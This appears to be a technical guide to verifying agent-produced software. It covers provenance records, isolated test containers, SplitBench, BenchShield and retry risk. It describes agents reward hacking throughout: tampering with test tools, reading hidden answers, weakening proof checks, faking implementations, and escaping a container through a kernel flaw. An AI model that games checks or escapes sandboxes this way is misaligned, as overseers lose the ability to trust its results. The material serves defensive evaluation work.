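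That drop can't be attributed to the neutral agent alone, because Cursor had also written a new version control system, made planners settle design questions themselves and begun splitting up files that had grown too large. The old system also made commits about 70 times as fast as the new one, and much of that work was probably wasted.

Cursor's experience is a good argument against sending every change from hundreds of workers through one agent. It applies much less to a job with three branches, where an integrator could delay little work. For the export, a neutral worker can resolve any conflict, and the evaluator still judges the result.

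### Merge queues and very large volumes

A merge queue tests each proposed change together with the main branch and the changes ahead of it, and merges it only if the tests pass. That would catch the faulty export, but only if one of the tests requests the file as an unauthorised user.

If the tests take half an hour and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge only 48 changes a day. In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou describes a game project where about forty agents produced roughly 175 commits a day. Yegge, who runs the project, gave up on the queue and instead lets changes pile up, merges 120 to 150 of them into the main branch at once, and sends agents to repair whatever breaks.

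Danjou, who sells merge queues, agrees with the arithmetic but objects that this loses the connection between a failing test and the agent that caused the failure. By the time the test fails, the agent has finished, and the repairers have to work out what it was trying to do. The objection seems right despite Danjou's commercial interest, and a provenance record would preserve some of the connection.

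A queue can also test several combinations in parallel, as Danjou recommends. It tests the first change alone, the first two together and the first three together, assuming that each will pass. If one fails, the queue has to retest everything behind it. If each change passes 95% of the time, ten in a row all pass only about 60% of the time, so this works best when the evaluator has already tested each patch separately.

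Anthropic's daily merges rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). The September rate is roughly one merge every three seconds. Anthropic reports that source control had become its biggest development bottleneck, and a team of seven replaced git with an in-house system, Scion, in five months.

At that volume, a merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account. The company now concentrates on automated tests that run after a merge and before deployment, and Claude fixes the resulting conflicts. In Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, the engineers who built Scion say they still review every change to it, but they check its intent and no longer read each line.

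Testing after the merge is compatible with a strict accept phase, as long as the exact files pass the tests before anything reaches users. But the main branch may be broken at any moment, so the operator should choose baselines only from commits that have passed. Few operators need any of this, and Anthropic presents Scion as unsuitable for general use.

### The provenance record

The provenance record links each part of the candidate to the work that produced it. The endpoint's entry could look like this, again with invented digests.

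| Field | Entry for the endpoint | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Endpoint ticket, 6b20… | Policy program |
| Baseline | 7c1e… | Operator's software |
| Worker and model version | Worker B, with exact versions of the model and the agent software | Enforcement program |
| Permissions | Access granted, and any refused calls | Enforcement program |
| Input digests | Query patch 52ab…, permission check e09d…, made-up records 3f68… | Enforcement program |
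| Output digest | Endpoint patch 91d4… | Operator's software |
| Checks run | Each test with its result and container image | Whoever ran the test |
| Merge edits | None | Evaluator, by repeating the merge |
| Verdict | Reject candidate c83e…, criterion 10 | Evaluator |

The worker fills in none of these fields. Even the model version should come from the model provider's response, because a model's output can misstate its own version.

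This record can expose the faulty merge before any test runs. The endpoint's entry lists permission check e09d… as an input, but the candidate contains the revised check, b41c…. A simple program can compare the two and report that the worker built the endpoint against code that has since been replaced. Each mismatch identifies a combination that nobody has tested, though not every mismatch is a fault.

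Git's history can't replace the record. *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* (Dohmke, 2026) points out that Git stores the changed lines and a message but not the reasons behind them. Its author field is also unreliable for agents' work. Amplifying, which tracks the output of coding agents, found that Cursor's background agent labels its commits, while changes an agent makes inside the editor appear under the developer's name.

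SmolForge proposes a similarly short record containing the source commit, its purpose, the affected components, the test evidence and a link to the agent's session. Reviewers open the session only when a decision is unclear, which is sensible because one of SmolForge's session logs was 18.9 megabytes. The proposal also keeps production credentials away from the agent that combines changes, so that agent can merge a candidate but can't release it.

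### What signatures and attestations prove

A digest can't show who made a record, but a signature gives evidence of that. Three established tools use signatures in different ways.

A signed commit proves that someone with a particular private key signed its exact files, message and link to the previous commit. It doesn't prove that the key's owner wrote the code, read it or ran a test. An agent working in a developer's account may be able to sign with the developer's key, so each worker should have its own key. Rebasing creates new commits, and the old signatures don't apply to them. The provenance record should therefore keep the worker's original commit, and whoever rebases it should sign the new one.

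The in-toto framework covers statements about software more generally. An in-toto attestation names an artifact by its digest, gives the type of statement and makes the statement. For example, the evaluator could sign an attestation that candidate c83e… failed criterion 10. Anyone with the evaluator's public key can confirm who made the statement and which files it concerns. The signature doesn't show whether the test was good or whether the evaluator ran it properly.

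In-toto also lets operators define their own types of statement, so one attestation can hold all nine fields of the provenance record. Operators can also sign a layout, which lists the required steps and the keys allowed to sign for each. If the layout allows only the evaluator's key to sign test results, a program will automatically reject results signed by a worker, which enforces part of the separation of duty.

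SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much to trust the record of a build. A build is the process that turns source files into a finished program. Version 1.2 of the specification has three build levels above level 0.

| Build level | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the program was built | The record may be mistaken or forged |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | A build may still interfere with the service or with another build |
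| 3 | A service that isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | The source code may be wrong |

Version 1.2 also defines levels for how a team manages its source code. The highest level requires two trusted people to review each change to a protected branch, so an AI evaluator's approval wouldn't be enough by itself.

Level 3 makes it very hard for a worker to substitute a different program after the tests. But a level 3 service would still build the faulty export as written and sign an accurate record of the build. For a job this small, it's enough to keep the provenance record where agents can't write to it and have the evaluator sign the verdict. The higher levels become worthwhile when other organisations install the program and have no other way to check where it came from.

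## Accepting the final artifact in an environment the candidate cannot write

Once the orchestrator submits the merged candidate, the evaluator has to run it, because reading the code won't reliably show whether an unauthorised customer can download the file. But while the candidate's code runs, it can change anything it has write access to, including the tests. In the execute phase, isolation kept workers away from each other and from the hidden tests. In the accept phase, it also has to keep the candidate's code away from the expected results and the verdict.

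### Why a sandbox around the worker is not enough

A worker can affect the result after it stops, through files it changed, tools it installed or processes it left running. Tests that run in the worker's own container depend on all of these. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent altered a tool that the test set-up used later, and the tests then reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Who Grades the Agent?* and sort the known attacks into six classes, which would affect the export job like this:

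| Kind of attack | What it would mean for the export |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The candidate reads the expected results of the hidden tests |
| Forged observations | The evaluator accepts a test report that the candidate's code wrote |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The candidate changes a test, or a tool that the test needs |
| Interference between cases | Something left over from one user's download changes the result for the next user |
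| Malicious evidence | The candidate returns a file that crashes the program reading it |
| Misuse of permitted access | The candidate uses an allowed service for something the job doesn't need |

A stronger sandbox doesn't prevent most of these attacks, because they use access that the test set-up grants. In a virtual machine, the tests would still run next to the worker's code. Houlamy and colleagues report that an automated auditor called BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. After a round of repairs, BenchJack still found working attacks on two benchmarks.

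Tests run in the worker's container can also give an evaluator the wrong result when nobody cheats. Suppose the endpoint worker installs a package for writing CSV files but forgets to add it to the application's list of required packages. The tests pass in that container, but the export fails wherever the package isn't already installed. Running the tests in a clean environment exposes the omission.

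### Three places to run the tests

The evaluator can run the tests in the worker's container, run them in a separate one, or run the candidate in a separate container and judge its outputs somewhere else.

| Design | What the candidate's code can reach during the tests | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shared container | The tests, the expected results and everything the worker left behind | All six kinds of attack |
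| Separate verifier container | The tests and usually the expected results | Reading the answers or altering the test report |
| Separate container, judging outside | The test inputs | Passing weak tests, or producing the right outputs by the wrong method |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the container the agent used, while DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, runs them in a separate one. Using a separate container removes leftover processes and altered tools, but DeepSWE applies the agent's patch there before testing, so any file in the patch is present when the tests run.

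Houlamy and colleagues cite two studies of how much a separate container helps. BenchShield found that a separate container would close most of the routes to a false score in four of the seven categories it modelled. In the other study, researchers moved the tests to a clean container and repeatedly hardened them, but the strongest attacker that could read the tests still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. A separate container is clearly better than a shared one, and it's probably enough for a change to the colour of the export button. When a false accept would have serious consequences, the judging should happen outside the container too.

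### How SplitBench works

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, is a framework for grading coding agents this way. In their main example, an agent adds a feature to ABS, a small scripting language. The feature lets programmers take characters from a text at regular steps, so `"abcdef"[::2]` should return every second character, `"ace"`. The original DeepSWE test keeps the input and the expected answer in one file, which runs beside the agent's code. SplitBench separates them in seven steps:

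1. It stops the agent's environment, so no running process can carry over.
2. It compares the files with the baseline and captures those that changed, with a digest of each. Only files within a set scope count, and the task limits their number and size. For ABS, the scope is the language's source code, without its test files or previously compiled files.
3. It copies the captured files onto a clean baseline and builds the modified language once.
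4. For each test case, it starts a fresh environment from that build and releases the inputs. The candidate receives `"abcdef"[::2]` but not `"ace"`.
5. A small program called an adapter runs each input and returns what came out. SplitBench accepts only output in a declared format, within a size limit.
6. A separate judging program, which the candidate can't reach, compares the returned value with `"ace"`.
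7. SplitBench destroys the environment and everything the candidate wrote there.

The full ABS task has 109 inputs in four cases. One input has a step of zero, which should return an error message, so the judging program compares errors as well as ordinary values.

SplitBench assumes that the candidate controls the whole environment in steps 4 and 5, including the adapter. The acceptance environment therefore has two parts: a disposable container that the candidate's code can write to, and a judging environment that it can't. A false report that every test passed has no effect, because the judging program checks only the returned values. To pass, the candidate has to return the right values for inputs it first sees after the agent has stopped. It can't send those inputs out of the container, which has no network connection.

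Some answers can be checked without running any of the candidate's code. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent finds the best chess moves from a picture of the board and writes them to a file, so the judging program only has to read the file. An evaluator could check the export's help page the same way.

A case fails if the candidate crashes, runs out of time or returns malformed output. If SplitBench's own infrastructure fails, the attempt has no verdict and never counts as a pass. *Bounded Loops* similarly distinguishes a rejection from a checker that cannot do its job. SplitBench also stores the outputs, so an operator can recompute a verdict without rerunning the candidate.

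### Converting existing tests

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading and another looked for ways to break it. The median task cost about $10 and took just under two hours. The second agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67. For example, one judging program let a number in the candidate's output determine how much memory it used, which could have exhausted the host's memory.

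Each conversion had to pass much the same trials as the export's tests, give plausible wrong solutions the same verdict as the original grader, and reject attacks written for that task. The original graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks, which shows how exposed they were. SplitBench accepted none, but this is not independent evidence, because a conversion that accepted an attack could not enter the study.

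A test of whether the converted tasks still graded honest work correctly had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt each task twice under both systems. Both graders then judged the same files from each attempt and agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). Agreement was 99.4% for Sonnet's work and 97.9% for GPT's.

Of the 18 disagreements, 12 came from agents that had changed the test files to suit their own code or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench ignored those files, while the original grader used them. In another five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. The last disagreement came from a candidate whose results varied between runs. Agreement with the original grader is therefore not quite the same as accuracy, since SplitBench was usually more accurate where the two differed.

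The comparison covers 175 tasks, because the tests for the other five depend on something that copied files don't include, such as a running server. It also leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement rate to 98.2%. Another 19 comparisons are missing for reasons such as tests that hung under both graders.

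Changing the grader didn't make the tasks much harder. In two runs under each system, Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks with the original and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times with the original, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. The agents worked for about the same time under both systems.

### Attacking SplitBench

In the most demanding test, Claude Opus 5.5 was told to get a passing verdict without solving the task. It made one attempt at each task with limited knowledge (the task and a description of SplitBench's design) and another with full knowledge (also the adapter and the judging code, but not the expected answers).

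| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's own safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
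| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The weak tests affected 34 tasks, 29 of them from Terminal-Bench. In one, an agent had to count the word fragments in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so an attempt could pass without counting anything. In another, the tests called a service through a library loaded from the agent's own files. For the export, the evaluator therefore has to send its requests with its own program, not one from the candidate. SplitBench keeps each task's original tests and therefore their weaknesses. When Houlamy and colleagues ran the 47 passing attempts through the original graders, 40 also passed there.

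The three faked implementations show a different limit, which is that the judging program checks the output values but not how the candidate produced them. An adapter has to load the candidate's code to run it, and in these attempts the code took over the adapter and supplied acceptable outputs without the requested feature. Someone reading the patch could well have noticed this, so the evaluator has good reason to keep a code review alongside its tests.

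Both conversion errors had passed the automated review. One conversion did not grade the server the agent had set up, and the other had a comment in its judging code that contained the answer. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have spotted both errors, and recommend a human review for anyone who doesn't run a full attack campaign.

Finding no flaw in SplitBench is encouraging, but the test had limits. Even if the 307 completed attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 1% is consistent with seeing no such passes. The same model wrote, reviewed and attacked the conversions, so it may have missed the same things each time. The instructions also ruled out escaping the container and attacking the network controls or the host machine. The researchers reviewed that code separately.

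They also ran the attacker on the original graders, but the model's safeguards interfered with 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71, and the other 16 passed both graders. So few attempts finished that the result is only suggestive. Terminal-Bench has released four versions since 2.0, and the latest has a hardened grader.

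### What SplitBench trusts and what it cannot grade

The operator has to keep only two things secret: the hidden test data and a random seed, from which SplitBench draws any random inputs. An attacker may know everything else. But SplitBench does trust three things:

- The containers or virtual machines enforce the limits that the operator configured.
- The people who wrote the tests described the task correctly.
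- SplitBench's own programs work, including those that read the candidate's output and control network access.

Containers may not deserve that much trust. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a known flaw in the operating system's kernel to act outside a container and take control of the machine. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack would defeat every boundary in their version of SplitBench, which uses ordinary containers. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes a strict setting that keeps each sandbox off the shared kernel and gives it no special privileges. METR recommends this setting for any evaluation that can run under it, and it also seems sensible for the accept phase.

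The 22 tasks that SplitBench could not convert indicate where else an evaluator would need another method. Four had a speed target, five needed special privileges or system paths, three asked for a running process, and two put their result outside any suitable scope. The other eight had practical problems, such as size limits and known good solutions that failed their own tests.

A candidate controls everything in its test environment, possibly including the clock, so the evaluator can't trust it to time itself. A candidate also can't hand over a running service as a set of files. The export is part of a running web application, but its candidate consists of files, so the evaluator can start a fresh copy of the application from them and time each download with a clock outside the container.

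Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, are another weak point. Most DeepSWE tasks include them, sometimes thousands of them. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the original test program's report of their results, which a candidate could forge, but it still judges the new feature by its outputs. An operator could reasonably make the same compromise, provided the evaluator turns the most important regression tests into checks of returned values. For the export, these might include the tests that check that customers can't get into each other's accounts.

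### Harbor's separate verifier

An operator who doesn't want to build all this can start with Harbor, the software framework that Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE share. On 15 May, Harbor (2026) announced an option to run a task's tests in a separate container. A configuration for the export could look like this:

```toml
artifacts = ["/work/export.patch"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"

[verifier.environment]
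network_mode = "no-network"
```

The first line names the file to copy from the worker's container. The other settings specify a separate container with no network connection. The test program in that container must then apply the patch to a clean copy of the application.

The operator should always set the mode explicitly, because Harbor's documentation gives conflicting defaults. *Core Concepts* lists the shared container as the default, while the page on environment variables lists the separate one. If the operator asks for a separate container without describing it, Harbor copies the worker's settings into it, including any passwords stored as variables.

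Harbor copies only the listed files and one standard folder, so the tests can't check running processes or anything else the worker forgot to save. According to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, if a file is missing, the software records the failure in a list and continues the run, so the evaluator has to check that list before relying on a result. Other software that runs Harbor tasks may add limits. For example, Prime Intellect's framework caps the copied files at 32 MiB by default, which could be too small for a job that produces a trained model.

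Harbor's later documentation describes ways to collect evidence from other containers, such as one running a database that the worker used. Harbor can run a command in that container to save the database's contents, and it stops the worker's container first so that leftover processes can't interfere. In a job with several steps, Harbor guarantees this order only for the last step, because the worker's container has to stay available until then. The evidence is also unreliable if the worker could run its own code in the database's container.

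In October 2026, Harbor added the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code under a restricted account inside the test container. This makes it harder for the code to read the answers or rewrite its own result. But the answers stay in the same container, protected only by file permissions, and Houlamy and colleagues note that each task's author must opt in to using the tool. It is a useful addition to a separate container, but weaker protection than moving the answers out.

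### Late tests and outside logs

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 300 office, media and consulting tasks. It adds the grading scripts and reference answers to the container only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read them while it works. This takes almost no effort to arrange. But the scripts still run among the agent's files, so adding them late is no substitute for a clean container.

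The benchmark's logging is more useful for the export. The agents work with mock services, such as email and customer records, that run outside the container. Each service logs every request it receives, and a separate program outside the container records the agent's tool calls. If an agent reports that it sent no email, the evaluator can check the mail service's log.

Ye and colleagues compared their full grading system with a language model that read the complete conversation and the grading code, but not the service logs or the final files. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system found (44%), and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors (13%). When it was also given the logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The full system's advantage must therefore have come mostly from the fixed rules it applied to the agent's actions, such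 as a ban on emailing anyone the task hadn't authorised. Twenty-seven violations are too few for a precise rate, but an evaluator should evidently use a program to check a log when the rule is exact.

For the export, the evaluator could replace the application's audit log with a mock logging service outside the test container. The candidate could still send a false entry, but it couldn't alter or delete an entry afterwards. The evaluator knows which downloads it requested, so a program can match the entries to those requests. The container then needs a connection only to that service.

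### Acceptance checklist for the export

The operator sets these permissions before the tests start. The last column covers the candidate's code while it runs, because that code can act even after every worker has stopped.

| Item | Orchestrator | Worker | Evaluator | Candidate's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen criteria | Read | Read those on its ticket | Read | None |
| Hidden tests and expected results | None | None | Read | Receives inputs only |
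| Baseline and submitted candidate | Read | None | Read | Read and write a disposable copy |
| Test container | None | None | Start it, send inputs, read outputs, delete it | Read and write |
| Judging environment | None | None | Read and write | None |
| Provenance record | Read | None | Read, and add results | None |
| Verdict | Read | None | Add, but not change afterwards | None |

The evaluator wrote the hidden tests, but it can only read them now because the operator has frozen them. The acceptance run then goes like this:

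1. The operator closes every ticket, stops the remaining agents and takes a copy of the candidate.
2. A fixed program compares the copy with the baseline and checks its digest against the submission. If the digest differs, or if any change lies outside the paths that the tickets allowed, the evaluator rejects the candidate.
3. The program checks the digests of the criteria and tests. If either is wrong, the run stops without a verdict until the operator has fixed the problem.
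4. In a clean container, the operator's software applies the changes to the baseline, builds the application and saves the result as an image. Test files and test settings come from the evaluator, never from the candidate.
5. For each case, the evaluator's software starts a new container from that image, with made-up records, and requests the file as a particular user.
6. It collects the response, the downloaded file and the audit entries, all within size limits, and times the download from outside.
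7. The judging program compares these outputs with the expected results.
8. A model from another developer tries the application in its own fresh container and reads the patch. A person confirms that the result matches what the customer meant by "authorised".
9. A fixed program checks that all 12 criteria have a result for this exact candidate. A missing result blocks acceptance.
10. The evaluator signs the verdict, and the operator's software stores the outputs and deletes the test containers.

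Steps 1 to 7 mostly follow SplitBench, and the rest apply the earlier rules on independence and missing checks. Nobody has tested the whole list as one procedure.

Fresh containers need some care in step 5, because certain faults appear only over several requests. For the employee who lost access that morning, a single case has to cover logging in as the employee, removing their access and requesting the file again, all in the same container. If the evaluator split these steps into two cases, the old login session would disappear between them and the test could pass for the wrong reason.

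### Moving from benchmarks to production

SplitBench discards the program after scoring it, whereas an accepted export goes to customers. The operator should therefore release the image saved in step 4, identified by its digest, rather than build the application again. A second build could pick up a newer package that nobody tested. The cases run in copies of the image, so they can't alter the one the operator releases.

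Production also depends on services that a test container can only imitate. The real database may have different access settings or hold older records that don't resemble the made-up data. After acceptance, the operator can release the export to a few users first, watch the audit log and keep a quick way to turn the feature off. The test containers should never hold production passwords, since the candidate's code could read them.

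Keeping tests secret is easier in production because an operator doesn't have to publish the export's tests. Both benchmarks in the SplitBench study are public, and 12 of the 64 passes without a solution relied only on published answers. But unlike a benchmark agent, which gets no feedback from the grader, a worker needs to know why its candidate failed, and repeated rejections can gradually reveal the hidden tests.

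The cost is also harder to spread over many uses. A benchmark's owner pays about $10 to convert a task and then uses it to grade many models, but the tests for a new feature may be used to judge only one job. They keep some value as regression tests, and most of the set-up can be reused for every later job on the same application.

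## Handling wrong verdicts, rejections and retries

A separate acceptance environment prevents the candidate from interfering with the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a stricter test doesn't help if the worker has already seen the answers.

### Six causes of a wrong verdict

| Cause | How it shows | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak criteria or tests | A deliberately wrong solution passes | Decompose: rewrite the criterion or its test |
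| Forbidden source | The output is right, but the records show no work that could have produced it | Delegate: remove the source from the ticket's access and replace any leaked tests |
| Settings inside the artifact | The result changes when the evaluator uses its own settings | Accept: take every setting from the evaluator |
| Check that passes when it crashes | A candidate that crashes or does nothing passes | Accept: count a missing result as a failure |
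| Unstable test | The same files pass once and fail once | Decompose if the test is at fault, execute if the candidate is |
| Evaluator error | The stored outputs contradict the verdict | Accept: correct the verdict, then measure the evaluator again |

This classification is engineering judgment, but most of the causes have documented cases. For instance, weak tests caused most of the false accepts in the SplitBench study. Benchmarks can also fail good work. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, so the defects had caused some of the earlier failures. Such defects can appear when outside software changes after a benchmark's release, which is a reason to rerun the known good solution before blaming a worker.

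Some checks pass when there is nothing to check. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gave an empty submission full marks. In *Bounded Loops*, a test of whether a set of accounts balanced still passed after the entries were gone. Tests of prohibitions also pass when the export is empty, so the evaluator should first confirm that it contains the expected records.

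When a candidate's results vary between runs, the evaluator can run the test several times on the known good solution. If those results vary too, the test needs repair. If only the candidate's results vary, the candidate is faulty, since an export that leaks the file one time in ten still has a leak. The evaluator should never rerun a failed test and keep only the pass.

### BenchShield's seven conditions

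Several of these causes remain even when the tests run in a separate container. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, September 2026) lists seven conditions for a trustworthy score, which it calls integrity dimensions, and estimates how many of the exposed tasks a separate verifier would protect.

| Dimension | What it requires | Effect of a separate verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected material | Removes most exposure |
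| Authority | The agent can't control the evaluator's files or tools | Removes most exposure |
| Handoff | Only declared artifacts enter the tests | Removes most exposure |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted test output | Removes most exposure |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped checks never count as passes | None |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers reveal nothing protected and don't affect later runs | Some |
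| Semantic adequacy | Passing means what the operator intended | None |

For the four dimensions marked "most", the share was between 82% and 95%. None of the six protections tested improved failure handling or semantic adequacy, because these depend on how a test interprets a result and not on who can reach it. Blocking the network removed only about 2% of the exposure it was meant to address, since most of the recorded exploits used something already on the machine. These figures are judgments about which past exploits each protection would have made impossible. Nobody reran the agents, and an agent blocked from one route might have tried another.

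An isolated verifier can still accept invalid work. In one Terminal-Bench 3 run, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. Its submission included a setting that weakened the check, so the verifier accepted an invalid proof. Zheng and colleagues point out that banning that one setting would not keep out others. The evaluator has to decide which settings a submission may contain.

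In the other run, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found a published copy of the hidden answers and built its submission from them. The submitted file was correct and arrived by the permitted route, so no test of the file could have shown where the answers came from. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same score.

The study's main dataset contains 456 runs, selected from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three people reviewed each run, and 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary work because the dataset includes deliberately elicited exploits. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, usually after legitimate work. A reviewer who reads only the start of a log would therefore miss most exploits.

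BenchShield is monitoring software for benchmarks. Before a run, it reads the task's files and traces the routes by which an agent could influence the score. Over five tries, this analysis found the complete route for 77% to 100% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack. During a run, BenchShield records events from outside the agent's control, such as which files enter the tests. Separate LLM auditors interpret ambiguous evidence but can't alter those records.

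BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs and was right about 121 of them (96%). It wrongly flagged three honest runs and classed two exploits as only possible exploits, but it did not pass any exploit as clean. It reported insufficient evidence for the other 18 runs. The full audit cost $5 to $10 per run, which is reasonable for checking permissions but too much for checking the colour of a button.

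### When to review the process

For most of the export, the customer only cares whether it works. The process matters if the ticket forbids a source, such as real customer data or another company's code. It also matters if the hidden tests may have leaked, because passing them would then be weak evidence that the export works for users the tests don't cover. A research report needs process review more often, since a correct figure may have no analysis behind it.

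Published answers make this worse. Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found the most evidence of invalid shortcuts in Frontier Science, a set of research questions. They found such evidence in 331 of its 494 runs, mostly of copying from the source paper. Runs that closely matched the paper scored an average of 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the rest.

The method separates three questions that a reviewer could easily confuse: whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether it affected the score. An agent that opens a hidden file without using it has broken a rule but has not necessarily received a false pass. The operator may still revoke its ticket.

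A transcript written by the agent is weak evidence on these questions, because the agent can leave things out or mislead the reader, and it may not know which files entered the tests. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the task, the transcript and the outcome, it judged 36% of runs correctly. That is worse than a coin toss, which suggests that the model and the human reviewers disagreed about what counts as cheating. The 36% comes from a separate sample of 40 runs, so it isn't directly comparable with BenchShield's 96%.

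Harbor reports a much better result on a collection of Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts. A small OpenAI model mislabelled only 5 of 837 cheating runs and flagged 2 of the 158 others. Most of the collection came from a team that had already described the cheating patterns, so the cases were probably easier to recognise. If cheating were rare, say 10 in 1,000 passing runs, a judge with the same error rates would catch nearly all of it but also flag about 12 honest runs, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

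Terminal-Bench adopted a process review for its 2.0 leaderboard after several cases of cheating, including one company's agent that contained encrypted solutions. Submitters must provide a transcript for every passing run, and a model reads all of them. A run that exploited a loophole scores zero. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific help, the whole submission is removed. Submitters can challenge a finding.

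Reading every pass is better than reading a sample when cheating is rare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot-checks may miss infrequent cheating. People confirmed each successful case that CAISI's own search tool found. Houlamy and colleagues also want transcript findings to inform a person rather than change the verdict automatically. For an important job, a model could read the enforcement program's log after every pass, using the transcript as a source of leads. If the model flagged a run, the release would pause until a person decided. The operator should also have someone read a few rejected runs, because reviewing passes cannot uncover false rejections.

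### How retries produce wrong passes

Suppose the evaluator accepts 2% of faulty candidates and a worker that can't do the task keeps submitting new ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For ten attempts this is about 18%. An operator can also set a limit on attempts by choosing an acceptable risk and using the formula to find the largest number that stays within it.

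| False-accept rate | Attempts allowed at 5% risk | Attempts allowed at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 21 |
| 1% | 5 | 10 |
| 2% | 2 | 5 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 |

Most workers succeed some of the time, so the operator also needs to know how far to trust a pass. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a pass multiplies the odds that work is correct by the evaluator's acceptance rate for correct work, divided by its false-accept rate. With rates of 90% and 2%, the multiplier is 45. If a worker is right half the time, its odds go from 1:1 to 45:1, and about 2% of its accepted work is wrong. If it is right only 5% of the time, its odds go from 1:19 to 45:19, and about 30% of its accepted work is wrong.

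More attempts don't improve these odds. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that retrying makes a pass more likely but can't lower the evaluator's false-accept rate. A late pass is less trustworthy than an early one, because repeated rejections suggest that the task is beyond the worker. Suppose the worker has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at half of its tickets and can never do the other half. With the same evaluator, a pass is wrong 6% of the time on the first attempt, 14% on the third and 47% on the sixth.

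Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems, with a penalty for each wrong solution that the evaluator passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing cost nothing, and could be zero for weak models facing a high penalty. The models are old, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current ones, but the penalty applies to any evaluator that makes mistakes.

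Real attempts are rarely independent. If a worker resubmits the same fault and the test is stable, the result repeats and the risk doesn't grow. But the risk grows faster than the formula predicts if each rejection helps the worker fit its code to the tests.

Requiring several checks to agree can reduce the risk of accepting faulty work, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the trade-off. With two independent checks, the false-accept rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, and the risk of a false accept over ten attempts falls from 18% to 0.4%. But two checks also reject more correct work, so good workers need more attempts. Much of the benefit disappears if the checks' errors are correlated, because both checks then tend to accept the same faulty candidates.

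### Fresh inputs and limited feedback

Detailed feedback can reveal the tests. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which agents learn from repeated feedback, one agent received the size of its error on each hidden case. It made more than 400 submissions and used the errors to reconstruct the answers. In another task, the judge reused one random seed, so agents could tune their work to that seed. The developers responded by combining or reducing the feedback, limiting submissions, adding waiting periods and testing on several hidden seeds.

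For the export, the operator can freeze a program that generates test users and records, then give it a new secret seed for each attempt so that the inputs change under the same rules. Continuing to work against the same visible tests is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that extra rounds of work didn't consistently close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the worst gaps often grew.

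A worker still needs to know what went wrong, and the models that Feng and colleagues tested completed more tasks when the user reported failures. A worker told only "rejected" would have to guess, which wastes attempts and may break parts that already work. A reasonable default is to name the failed criterion and describe the behaviour in general terms: "Criterion 10: a logged-in customer who is not authorised received the file." This is enough to begin a repair without revealing which customer the test used or how it made the request.

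If the worker can't find the fault from that description, the evaluator can release the failing test as a sample test. The evaluator then writes a new hidden test for the same criterion, with the usual trials and a new digest.

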